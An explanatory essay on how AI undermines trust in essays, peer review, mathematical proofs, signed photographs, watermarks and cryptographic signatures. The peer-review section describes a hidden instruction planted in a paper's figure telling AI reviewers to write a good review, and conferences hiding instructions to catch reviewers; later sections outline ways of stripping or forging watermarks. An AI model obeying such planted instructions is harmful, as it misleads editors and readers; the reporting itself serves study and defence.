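The main obstacle to vivas is staff time. For a module of 250 students, 15-minute vivas with two examiners and five minutes for notes would take about 167 staff hours. A three-hour written exam with one invigilator for every 30 students would take about 27, plus marking time. Vivas are also hard on students who stammer, freeze under questioning or are working in a second language. Sending questions in advance would help them, but would also give others time to prepare answers with AI.

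Draft histories are a less expensive check. The student writes in software that records each change, and the teacher can consult the record if they doubt that the student wrote the essay. The Slow Panic cites a 2024 experiment in which software used keystroke records to tell composing from copying with 99% accuracy. But the participants weren't trying to fool the software, and a program could type out an AI essay with pauses and false starts. The records can also reveal a disability or a student's working hours, so honest students give up some privacy to protect themselves.

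### Assignments that allow AI

Teachers can also allow AI and grade something else, such as how well a student finds the errors in a generated answer. That removes the need to police the tool and gives students practice they may need at work, but it doesn't show what they can do without AI. *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (2025) describes a programming course in which 41 students averaged 62.8 on supervised exams and far more on homework for which they could use AI. Nobody had cheated, but the homework marks were still a poor measure of what the students had mastered.

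The paper proposes setting linked problems instead of separate ones. Newer models are much better at long chains of steps, so this is unlikely to give students who understand the material a lasting advantage. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend setting some tasks that exclude AI and others that expect it. Universities still need to supervise the tasks that exclude it.

### Was the essay ever a good measure?

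Some of the old confidence in essays was misplaced. As with application letters, some students could get help or pay for it, and markers could mistake fluent English for clear thinking. Isley and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, essays improved mostly in grammar, style and clarity, and less in substance. International applicants' essays improved most. If a history course isn't meant to test English, help with the language might make its marks fairer.

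That is a good argument against relying on essays to rank students, but a weaker one against setting them. Over several weeks, a student writing an essay can follow one source to another, discover their first argument fails and start again. A three-hour exam leaves no time for this, and a graduate who has only sat exams may never have done it.

Universities could keep the long essay as practice and base the grade on a supervised exam or a viva about it. Serrano has similarly stopped counting weekly homework towards the grade. Students then gain nothing by cheating on it, but those with a job or four other courses also have less reason to do it. A viva on the essay gives students more reason to do the work, because they have to understand what they submitted, but it takes the most staff time.

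Employers can't see which of these choices a university made. Serrano warned that "sooner or later the market is going to find out" if Brown graduates have not done the work. Until then, weak graduates benefit from the reputation that earlier students earned, and honest graduates suffer once that reputation is lost. A university could reduce this problem by listing supervised marks separately on the transcript, so that employers could give them more weight.

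## Research papers and peer review

An academic's career depends on published papers. In peer review, a journal editor usually sends a manuscript to two or three specialists, who read it without pay and advise whether to publish it. The reviewers don't visit the laboratory or repeat the experiment, and in many fields they never see the raw data. They assume that the authors did what the paper describes, then judge whether the method is sound and supports the conclusion.

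### What a competent manuscript used to show

This assumption was easier to make when few outsiders could write a convincing manuscript. Twenty competent pages of immunology, with suitable reagents in the methods and the right disputes in the discussion, had probably taken someone weeks to write, after years of reading. Someone who had done that much work also had a career to lose if colleagues caught them cheating. Data Leverage, a blog on AI and the people who produce its data, describes polish as an easy proxy that communities used for an item's real value, with peer review as its main example.

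A language model can now write the text of a fake paper in minutes and invent the data, and image software can supply a plausible microscope picture. In 2023, Italian eye surgeons had GPT-4 invent records for a trial of 300 patients that falsely favoured one operation over another. Specialists who examined the file for the journal Nature found first names that didn't match the patients' recorded sex and too many ages ending in 7 or 8. A forger who read their critique could avoid both mistakes.

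The threat of career damage also deters authors less when they don't have a career yet. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the Journal of Medical Ethics published and later retracted a paper whose only author was a high school student. The student had used AI to find and understand sources without verifying them, and some didn't exist.

Invented references are becoming more common in biomedical papers. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. According to Retraction Watch, one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. An invented reference is good evidence that nobody checked the list, but the experiment may still be real. Three editors of an education journal published an editorial in which at least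 nine of the 31 references were wrong or nonexistent. A forger who looks up every reference can avoid such errors, so the rate could fall as AI tools improve without papers becoming more honest.

### More papers, and prose that means less

The broadest measurements come from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science* in 2025. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted publicly before peer review, dating from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (strongest in physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law).

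The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and used the differences in word choice to recognise later abstracts written with AI. They treated an author as an AI user from the first abstract that matched. They then compared the number of papers that author posted each month before and after that abstract with the monthly numbers for similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

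| Server | Rise in output, all AI users | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 37.7% | 23.7% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 89.3% | 40.0% |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

Kusumegi and colleagues caution that they can't show AI caused the increase. They can date an author's first use of AI only from a paper, so someone entering a productive spell is more likely to be counted as a new user then. Researchers with a backlog of results may also have been the keenest to try AI. However, output rose most among researchers likely to be writing in a second language, as one would expect if AI saved people time on writing.

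The team also tested whether difficult prose still went with good research. They used the Flesch Reading Ease score,

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

where a lower score means harder reading. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43, and one with 25 words and 1.9 syllables scores about 21. Among papers with no sign of AI, those with harder prose were more likely to have reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among AI-assisted papers, those with harder prose were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

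Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI language often disguises weak science, but the reversal could also have other causes. Authors who edited the AI's output least may have submitted the most complex prose, and they may also have been less careful in their research. Some reviewers may have marked down papers that sounded machine-written. Under any of these explanations, an editor who doesn't know whether the authors used AI can learn little from how sophisticated a paper sounds.

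Researchers disagree about how much scientific writing has changed. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 21.36 million abstracts and found a sharp shift in 2024 towards harder words and simpler sentences, especially among scholars whose working language isn't English. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined measures such as vocabulary and the density of scientific terms, and concluded that the systemic impact "remains limited". Even if the language has changed little, journals and preprint servers still have to handle more papers.

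### Limits on submissions

arXiv's volunteer moderators don't review papers in depth, but they do screen them. The server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The papers submitted in that last month also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris, announcing new limits for arXiv, explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how quickly anyone could produce papers, so moderators had to restrain only the few people far above it.

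Since 1 October 2026, each person can submit at most two papers a month and have at most three active at once. Rejected papers count towards the total. Avasthi (2026), a researcher, objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the hours volunteers can spare, even though a scientist with AI and an automated laboratory may get from a question to a result in days. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the person who submits, not to the other authors, so members of a large team can take turns submitting.

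In October arXiv received a record 42,152 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, though nobody knows how many would have arrived without the cap on prolific authors. The cap can do little about the volume, which comes from tens of thousands of people submitting one paper each.

arXiv also punishes carelessness. Under a penalty quoted by FlowingData (2026), authors who leave "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check AI output face a one-year ban. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. CERN Courier (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that count, such as citations to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's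 *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale. It leaves careful authors free to use AI, and it also leaves careful forgers alone.

### Reviews that nobody wrote

Conferences have the same problem with submissions, and they also have to find reviewers. ICLR received about 19,500 papers for its 2026 meeting, over two and a half times as many as for 2024, although much of that growth comes from more people working on AI. The papers received about 75,800 reviews, which would take about 300,000 hours at four hours each.

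Pangram, the company whose detector did best in Jabarian and Imas's tests, estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews entirely. If those were spread at random, a paper with four reviews would have had a 61% chance of getting at least one fully AI-written review. Pangram sells detectors, so it benefits from alarming figures, but its detector rarely raised false alarms in independent tests, which makes an estimate this large hard to dismiss.

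A peer review has always been evidence of effort as well as advice. An editor who read two pages of specific criticism could infer that a specialist had studied the paper. Some authors now write for AI reviewers instead. In a figure in one paper, the fraud investigator Nick Brown found a hidden instruction, in tiny type the same colour as the graph, for any AI reading it to write a "balanced but ultimately good review". The paper had already appeared in a biomechanics journal, and Retraction Watch reports that the publisher retracted it.

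The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning used the same trick to catch reviewers using AI. They hid instructions in the papers that would make an AI include particular phrases in its review. They then rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but used it anyway. The trick works only on people who paste in the whole file and don't read the result closely.

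AI could still help an editor who uses it openly. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest software that flags inconsistent methods and verifies claims. Co-author Mathijs de Vaan said in CEP's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that the next step is to see whether language models can pick out the more rigorous articles. Such software would help honest authors by finding their mistakes, but a forger could run similar software before submitting and revise the paper until nothing was flagged.

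### Honest help and paper mills

A biologist who did the experiment and asks AI to improve the English has not misled anyone about the science. Lin and colleagues think such help may bring more people into scientific authorship. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that AI users cited 11.9% more books than before, along with newer and less famous work, so AI may be helping them find research they would have missed. (Citing a book doesn't prove that they read it.)

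Research fraud means inventing the work itself, and it doesn't require AI. Retraction Watch reports that a Princeton student said she had not carried out the experiments described in her retracted paper. Paper mills sell invented work, either as finished papers or as a place on the list of authors. In 2026 China's health commission disclosed 28 misconduct cases involving fabricated data, traded papers and guest authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). Another Retraction Watch investigation described a network whose papers had been accepted by major journals and featured at leading medical societies' conferences.

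AI makes it cheaper for a paper mill to produce a paper, but the mill still has to get it past reviewers. Some mills do this by recommending reviewers whose email accounts they control. One biology journal has pulled more than 100 articles from special issues because of manipulated peer review. Editors can prevent the simplest version of this fraud by finding reviewers themselves and writing to them at their university addresses.

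AI-text detectors would be a poor way to find paper mills. They already lead to false accusations against students, and they would also flag a biologist who used AI only to improve their English, while missing a mill that employed human writers.

### When anyone can check the content

A mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so a reader can check it without knowing who wrote it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript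 and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others, and the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend expected people to find more errors.

Specialists would need years to read hundreds of research proofs closely. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this mathematics' "trust bottleneck", since nobody can personally verify every result they use. About 45% of OpenAI's papers, but none of the three withdrawn ones, came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

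A Lean user writes a theorem in a formal language, then a proof that breaks down into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from axioms, definitions or results already proved. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes this as a trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs.

A proof that the sum of two even numbers, *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, is even must supply a whole number *k* for which *a* + *b* = 2*k*. The choice *k* = *m* + *n* works. If a sign error makes it *k* = *m* − *n*, the equation no longer holds in general, and the proof assistant's kernel rejects the proof whether a professor or a machine wrote it.

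The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the blog's version is false. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, though it has no valid proof.

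A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of a statement easier than the advertised one. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture. A reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would think the computer had checked more than it had.

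Even reading the statement can take a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The original proof ran to thousands of pages. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in the statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the crucial definitions. Buzzard still regards the proof as strong evidence that the definitions are right, since a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false.

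The checker can have faults too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a bogus AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. Lean's developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, say they fixed the bug an hour after someone reported it. A second, separately written checker didn't have that bug, but Kumar could exploit a different bug in it at the same time (Lean, 2026). Running several checkers makes it much harder for a false proof to pass, and people can recheck old proofs once a bug is fixed.

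AI has also made this kind of check easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. The check can still require a lot of computing power. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent a computer with 96 cores. But a referee doesn't have to follow the argument line by line.

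Lean also doesn't show which theorems deserve attention. It will accept a proof of a trivial fact about even numbers as readily as a solution to a sixty-year-old problem. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that rushing to put the whole subject into Lean would probably do lasting damage, because people would have to build on the resulting definitions for years.

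### What could do the same job elsewhere

No program can check from a paper whether a scientist gave 200 mice a drug. The best substitute is to share the data and code, so that another researcher can rerun the analysis and find a wrong formula or a missing group of patients. Raw data can also expose fabrication. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist who screened trials for the journal *Anaesthesia*, reported in 2021 that he had found false data in 2% of trials when he could see only the manuscript, and in 44% when he had the records of individual patients. The journal had often requested these records where it already had doubts, so 44% is not a typical rate of fraud. But without the records, he would have missed most of these cases.

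Requesting a paper's data is useful even before anyone analyses the reply. In a widely reported paper on AI use, based on a survey of 1,923 adults, a psychologist noticed that some bars in a chart didn't match their labels. The author, who runs an AI company, refused to share the data with the editors, and the journal retracted the paper. An author may have a good reason to refuse when the records are private, so journals need a secure way for an independent person to inspect them.

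The fabricators Carlisle found were mostly people working with spreadsheets. An AI system can produce cleaner fake records, and code that turns fake data into the published result will run perfectly, so records made by someone other than the author are useful. A sequencing machine writes a large raw file with the time and the instrument's serial number, and the facility that owns the machine has a booking and an invoice. A forger would have to fake all of these consistently or recruit someone at the facility. Survey companies and hospital pharmacies keep similar records. The check is much weaker if the author owns the machine and can alter its log.

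Registered reports reduce what researchers gain by inventing a striking result. Researchers submit their question and method before collecting any data, reviewers criticise the plan, and the journal promises to publish the study if they follow it, whatever they find. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. A researcher could still skip the experiment and invent a dull result, so the journal would also need the raw records. The format suits planned experiments better than chance discoveries or work on historical archives.

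Replication, in which another team repeats the study, comes nearest to checking the claim itself, but it is slow. One project set out in 2013 to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers, and by 2021 it had completed 50 experiments from 23 of the papers. A failed replication doesn't prove fraud, because the second team may have used slightly different cells. Journals can't replicate every submission, but funders could pay for replication where doctors or governments are about to act on a result.

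Data Leverage suggests an easier measure, publishing the full record of an author's exchanges with AI. This would help readers see where an honest author had relied on the model, but it would do little against a forger, who could edit the record or have another model write one.

### The pull of famous names

Editors don't have time for all of this, but they can read an author's name in a second. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely more on authors' pedigree and institution as prose becomes uninformative, which would undo some of the benefit AI has brought to outsiders. arXiv has already moved in this direction. It now requires first-time contributors to have an endorsement from an established author, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

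A 2022 experiment by Jürgen Huber and colleagues suggests that an author's name can strongly affect peer review. They sent reviewers the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague, and varied which name, if any, the reviewers saw. Of those who saw only the junior author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw the laureate's.

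A researcher's reputation is some evidence of honesty, since a well-known researcher has more to lose from fraud and has usually done real work before. It is much weaker evidence that a particular paper is right, and paper mills can buy famous co-authors. Journals could have staff confirm who the authors are and where the data came from, while reviewers judge the paper without seeing names. That would protect an unknown researcher from the 17-point penalty in Huber's experiment, but only if their laboratory can afford to keep the records the staff ask for.

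## Signed files and watermarks

A fabricated experiment is harder to pass off when a machine outside the author's control has logged the data. Signed files apply the same idea to photographs and recordings. The camera or program that makes a file attaches a record of how the file was made, and cryptography binds the record to the file so that any later change can be detected. A viewer can then check the record instead of judging the picture by eye, which people do badly. The main open standard for such records is content credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which says it includes over 300 organisations, institutions and individuals (C2PA, 2025).

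### From the camera to the reader

Suppose a photojournalist photographs a flooded bridge with a camera that supports content credentials. The camera first computes a hash, a number calculated from the contents of the file. The usual method, SHA-256, produces a hash of 256 binary digits for a file of any size. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the original.

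The camera puts the hash into a short record, along with details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a private key. The key is a very large number, which the camera combines with the record to compute another number, the digital signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The public key can't produce signatures, so the camera's maker can safely publish it.

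A reader also needs to know whose key it is. A company called a certificate authority confirms this by issuing a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular product or organisation. C2PA keeps a list of authorities that meet its requirements. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm that they have reached a bank's real website.

At the newspaper, an editor crops the photograph. The camera's hash no longer matches the file, so the editing program writes a new record with the new file's hash and a note of the crop. The program includes the camera's record as history and signs the result with its own key. When a reader opens the published picture in an app that supports the standard, the app recomputes the hash, checks the newest signature and traces the certificate back to the list. It can also check whether the authority has since withdrawn the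 certificate.

The reader's app can't check the crop itself. According to C2PA's explainer, the original photograph usually isn't in the published file, so nobody who receives that file can recompute the original's hash. The editing program did so when the editor opened the photograph, and it recorded the result. The reader therefore relies on every program in the chain having worked properly. If someone had cropped the picture in software without content credentials, the next program's signature would have covered that crop too, with no entry describing it.

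### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential proves that a file contains exactly the bytes that someone signed with a particular key, and that a listed authority vouched for the key's holder. C2PA doesn't claim to show whether the picture is true. The photojournalist could have paid people to wade through the water, or could publish a photo of a real flood from 2019 as this morning's. If the photo was signed honestly with an accurate time, the credential would reveal the old date but not the staging.

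A forger can also point a signing camera at a screen that shows an AI-generated flood. The camera then signs an accurate record of the light that reached its sensor. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a check that the subject was three-dimensional, not a flat image. Apple introduced a rival system, Reference Image, in September 2026, and InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers immediately raised the same problem. Apple analyses the sensor data for signs of fraud, but its technical paper doesn't specify whether it looks for photographs of screens. Sam Gregory points this out in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), drawing on more than a decade of building similar tools for human rights groups. A depth check wouldn't catch a staged scene, because the actors are three-dimensional.

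### When a camera signs a fake

Nikon added content credentials to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault in them on 4 September, according to a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. Adam Horshack, a contributor to that site, had found that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he then generated an image of a pug flying an aeroplane and got a Z6 III to sign an exact digital copy of it. He obtained a valid signature on a false record without stealing a key or breaking the cryptography.

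Nikon suspended the service, which stopped more users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could go on signing. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, including those of photographers who had done nothing wrong. Revocation works only if whoever checks the picture rejects revoked certificates, and heise online's *Photo news* notes that other verification sites went on accepting the falsified images.

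A stolen key would cause the same trouble, as would a certificate that an authority issued to an impostor. In each case, after one hard job, the forger can make fakes with almost no effort until someone notices. Signing therefore replaces the effort each forgery used to take with one much harder task.

Apple aims to make forgery harder still. Apple (2026) criticises C2PA-based systems for attaching the record after capture, which leaves an opening for anyone who can feed false pixels to the software or take over the device. In Reference Image mode, the camera's sensor chip signs the raw pixels before the phone's software receives them. Gregory explains that each sensor creates its own key pair on the factory line and never releases the private key. The phone also collects a signed time from Apple before and after the shot, so the photograph must have been taken between the two. It fetches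 the earlier time about every 15 minutes on average, which is precise enough to distinguish a photograph of this morning's flood from one of an old flood.

Raw pixels have to be processed into a viewable picture. If the photographer chooses, Apple's servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing and add Apple's own signature, which is the same on every Reference Image. Outsiders then can't tell whether two pictures came from one phone, which matters to someone photographing police violence. Apple can also revoke a fraudulent image without exposing who took it. The drawback is that everyone has to trust one company's servers. Apple also holds in reserve a secret AI model that scores how closely the data resemble the output of its sensors.

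### Files without credentials

Most genuine files have no credential, and many that start with one lose it. Social media platforms shrink and recompress pictures, and C2PA acknowledges that this routinely removes or corrupts credentials. Its remedy is to keep a copy of the credential in an online store and find it through an identifier hidden in the picture or by searching for a near match. That search can return the wrong picture, so C2PA recommends that a person review the match. Both methods help only if someone stored the credential and the platform looks for it.

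Support has grown quickly among the companies that make cameras and AI systems. Gregory lists Google, OpenAI and TikTok among those using the C2PA standard, and Google has built it into the camera of its Pixel phones. Coverage is still patchy. Apple's Reference Image works only on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and only when the user switches it on. iClarified (2026) reports that Apple left it out in China at launch and disabled capture on iPhones in the European Union. Sony has opened its service to individual photographers, but they need a paid licence (Stout, *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*), and as of December 2026 it covers only still images. These tools do little for people using ordinary phones, such as a worker who secretly films a manager.

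Platforms have been slower to show credentials to their users, and a credential can't have much effect if nobody sees it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see this. The test used a single video and is now more than a year old.

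The gaps make it dangerous to treat unsigned files as false. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 genuine photographs and 10 fakes, and none of the fakes has a credential. If 5% of the genuine photographs have one, the unsigned pile contains 950 genuine pictures and 10 fakes, so about 1% of it is fake. If 95% have one, the pile contains 50 genuine pictures and 10 fakes, so one in six is fake. A missing credential therefore means very little now. It would mean more if nearly everyone used credentials, but that would be hard on people whose phones are too old to add them. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and it warns against assuming anything from their absence alone. A politician caught on an unsigned recording still has an incentive to claim that the missing credential shows it is fake.

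### Hiding a pattern in a picture, a voice or a sentence

Watermarks mark what AI has made rather than what a camera has recorded. In a simple image watermark, the AI system makes some pixels slightly lighter and others slightly darker, following a secret pattern too faint to see. A checker who knows the pattern compares it with the picture. The matches and mismatches roughly cancel out in an unmarked picture, but in a marked one the matches add up over hundreds of thousands of pixels. Audio watermarks make similar changes that listeners can't hear. Current systems, such as Google's SynthID, mostly use neural networks to place and read the pattern, but the checker still looks for a match too strong to be chance.

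Text has no spare pixels, so the pattern has to go into the choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of likely ones. (Strictly, it chooses tokens, which are words or parts of words.) In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and the model leans towards green. The division changes with every word, so a reader notices nothing. The checker applies the same rule and counts the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, the test is

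z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

where *T* is the number of words, *G* the number of green ones, and *z* how many standard deviations the count lies above what chance would give.

Suppose the model picks green words 75% of the time. A 200-word passage would then contain about 150 green words, compared with about 100 by chance, so *z* is about 7. If an editor replaces some words at random, each replacement can affect two tests, because the new word may be red and it also changes which words count as green in the next position. If the editor replaces half the words, only about a quarter of the neighbouring pairs stay intact, and the green share falls to about 56%.

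| Passage | Expected green words | Chance of as many in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words, unedited | 15 | About 1 in 50 |
| 200 words, unedited | 150 | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 200 words, a fifth replaced | 132 | Less than 1 in 100,000 |
| 200 words, half replaced | About 112 | About 1 in 20 |
| 2,000 words, half replaced | 1,125 | Less than 1 in 10 million |

A university would probably be right to act on the second row and wrong to act on the first or fourth. At least in theory, anyone can calculate a watermark test's false alarm rate in advance, unlike an essay detector's. The test works poorly on short answers and on passages where the model has little choice of words, such as a quotation or a list of capital cities.

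Paraphrasing damages a watermark more than swapping words does, because it also changes their order. Kirchenbauer's team later found that after people had thoroughly paraphrased marked text, detecting the watermark took about 800 tokens on average, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had built an accurate text watermark but that rewording with another model could defeat it. The company also worried that the watermark would stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language, and had not released it at that point.

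Image and audio watermarks generally survive the accidental changes that strip a credential, such as resizing, better than they survive deliberate attempts to remove them. In 2025 Kassis and Hengartner, who had earlier defeated banks' voice checks, reported an attack on a range of image watermarks that left even the most robust one detectable in only 43% of images. The same year, Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarks against many kinds of distortion and found none that withstood them all. These are laboratory attacks, and most people who post AI pictures won't attempt one, but a fraudster seeking €95 million might.

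People can also avoid the watermark. A company that runs its model on its own servers can mark everything the model produces, but users of an open model run it on their own computers and can leave out the step that adds the watermark. Researchers have tried to train the pattern into the model, but users can retrain the model to remove it. A watermark check can therefore give good evidence that a particular company's system made a file, but almost no evidence that a file was made without AI.

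Even a positive result can mislead if someone has copied the watermark. In 2024 Nikola Jovanović and colleagues imitated text watermarks for under $50, and their imitations passed detection more than 80% of the time. A forger who could do the same with pictures might add an AI watermark to a genuine photograph of a crime. The defendant could then cite the watermark as evidence that the photograph was fake, rather than just claim it.

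Apple (2026) describes a set of features that combines the two approaches, with signed photographs, information stored with each image, and upcoming support for SynthID. A picture could then carry evidence that it came from a camera or from an AI system, but most pictures will probably carry neither for years to come.

### Labelling laws

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a form that machines can detect. People and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the material is artificial, with looser rules for obvious satire and art. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

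California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. It applies to generative AI systems available in the state that have more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in the output, offer users a visible label and supply a free tool for checking files. A 2025 amendment delayed the start from January to August 2026 and extended the law to other companies. From 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find and may not knowingly strip it. Websites that host AI models may not knowingly offer models that leave out the disclosure, also from 2027. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must give users the option of recording where a picture came from.

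The platform rule may matter most, because it applies where legitimate files lose their records. Neither law will do much to stop fraudsters, who already face prison for fraud and are unlikely to worry about a missing label.

### The cost of forging a signature

Digital signatures also depend on forgery being difficult. A forger could work out the private key from the public one, but this would take an impractical amount of computing. For a common type based on elliptic curves, the best published general attack on a 256-bit key needs about 2¹²⁸ steps. A billion computers, each performing a trillion steps a second, would take around 11 billion years. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, but people trust the method because experts have spent decades looking for one without success.

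AI systems now also search for weaknesses in signature schemes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that no production system was using. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that a full attack of this kind is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages of their choice. A forger who could do this to a scheme in use could sign a fake photo as any newspaper that relied on it, without having to trick a camera.

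The more serious news came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. They did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods, say how much easier an attack has become or mention content credentials.

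Others have said more about what might be affected. The US National Security Agency had already advised operators of national security systems on 2 December to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key cryptography, needs replacing. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the advisory that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA might do as a stopgap. His inference is an informed guess that neither company has confirmed.

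If Valsorda is right, content credentials have a problem. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate* lists elliptic-curve and RSA signatures for them. Docs.rs' *Enum c2pa::SigningAlg*, a 2024 software reference, permits seven options, all from those two families. Two of the seven normally use the 256-bit curves that Valsorda suspects. C2PA plans to add ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, once common cryptographic software supports it reliably. Many passkeys also use 256-bit curves, so banks that replaced voiceprints with passkeys would have to upgrade too.

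In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) reads the joint statement as a strong sign that no general collapse is imminent. That seems fair for the coming months. But both companies moved up their own switch to post-quantum systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive change that suggests they don't consider the risk remote.

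Post-quantum standards use different mathematical problems from RSA and elliptic curves, because a large quantum computer could solve the older ones. HAWK was also a post-quantum candidate, so the label doesn't guarantee security. But Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that this is about the best time for AI to have become good at breaking codes, because the world is already choosing replacements and can reject weak ones before adopting them.

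Someone who works out a camera's private key in 2030 could sign a fake and date it 2025, which would cast doubt on every real photograph already signed with that key. An independent time-stamp prevents this by showing that a file existed before the forger could have made it, but only if the time-stamping service's own signature is still secure. News archives and courts would therefore want post-quantum time-stamps on important files before an attack becomes practical.

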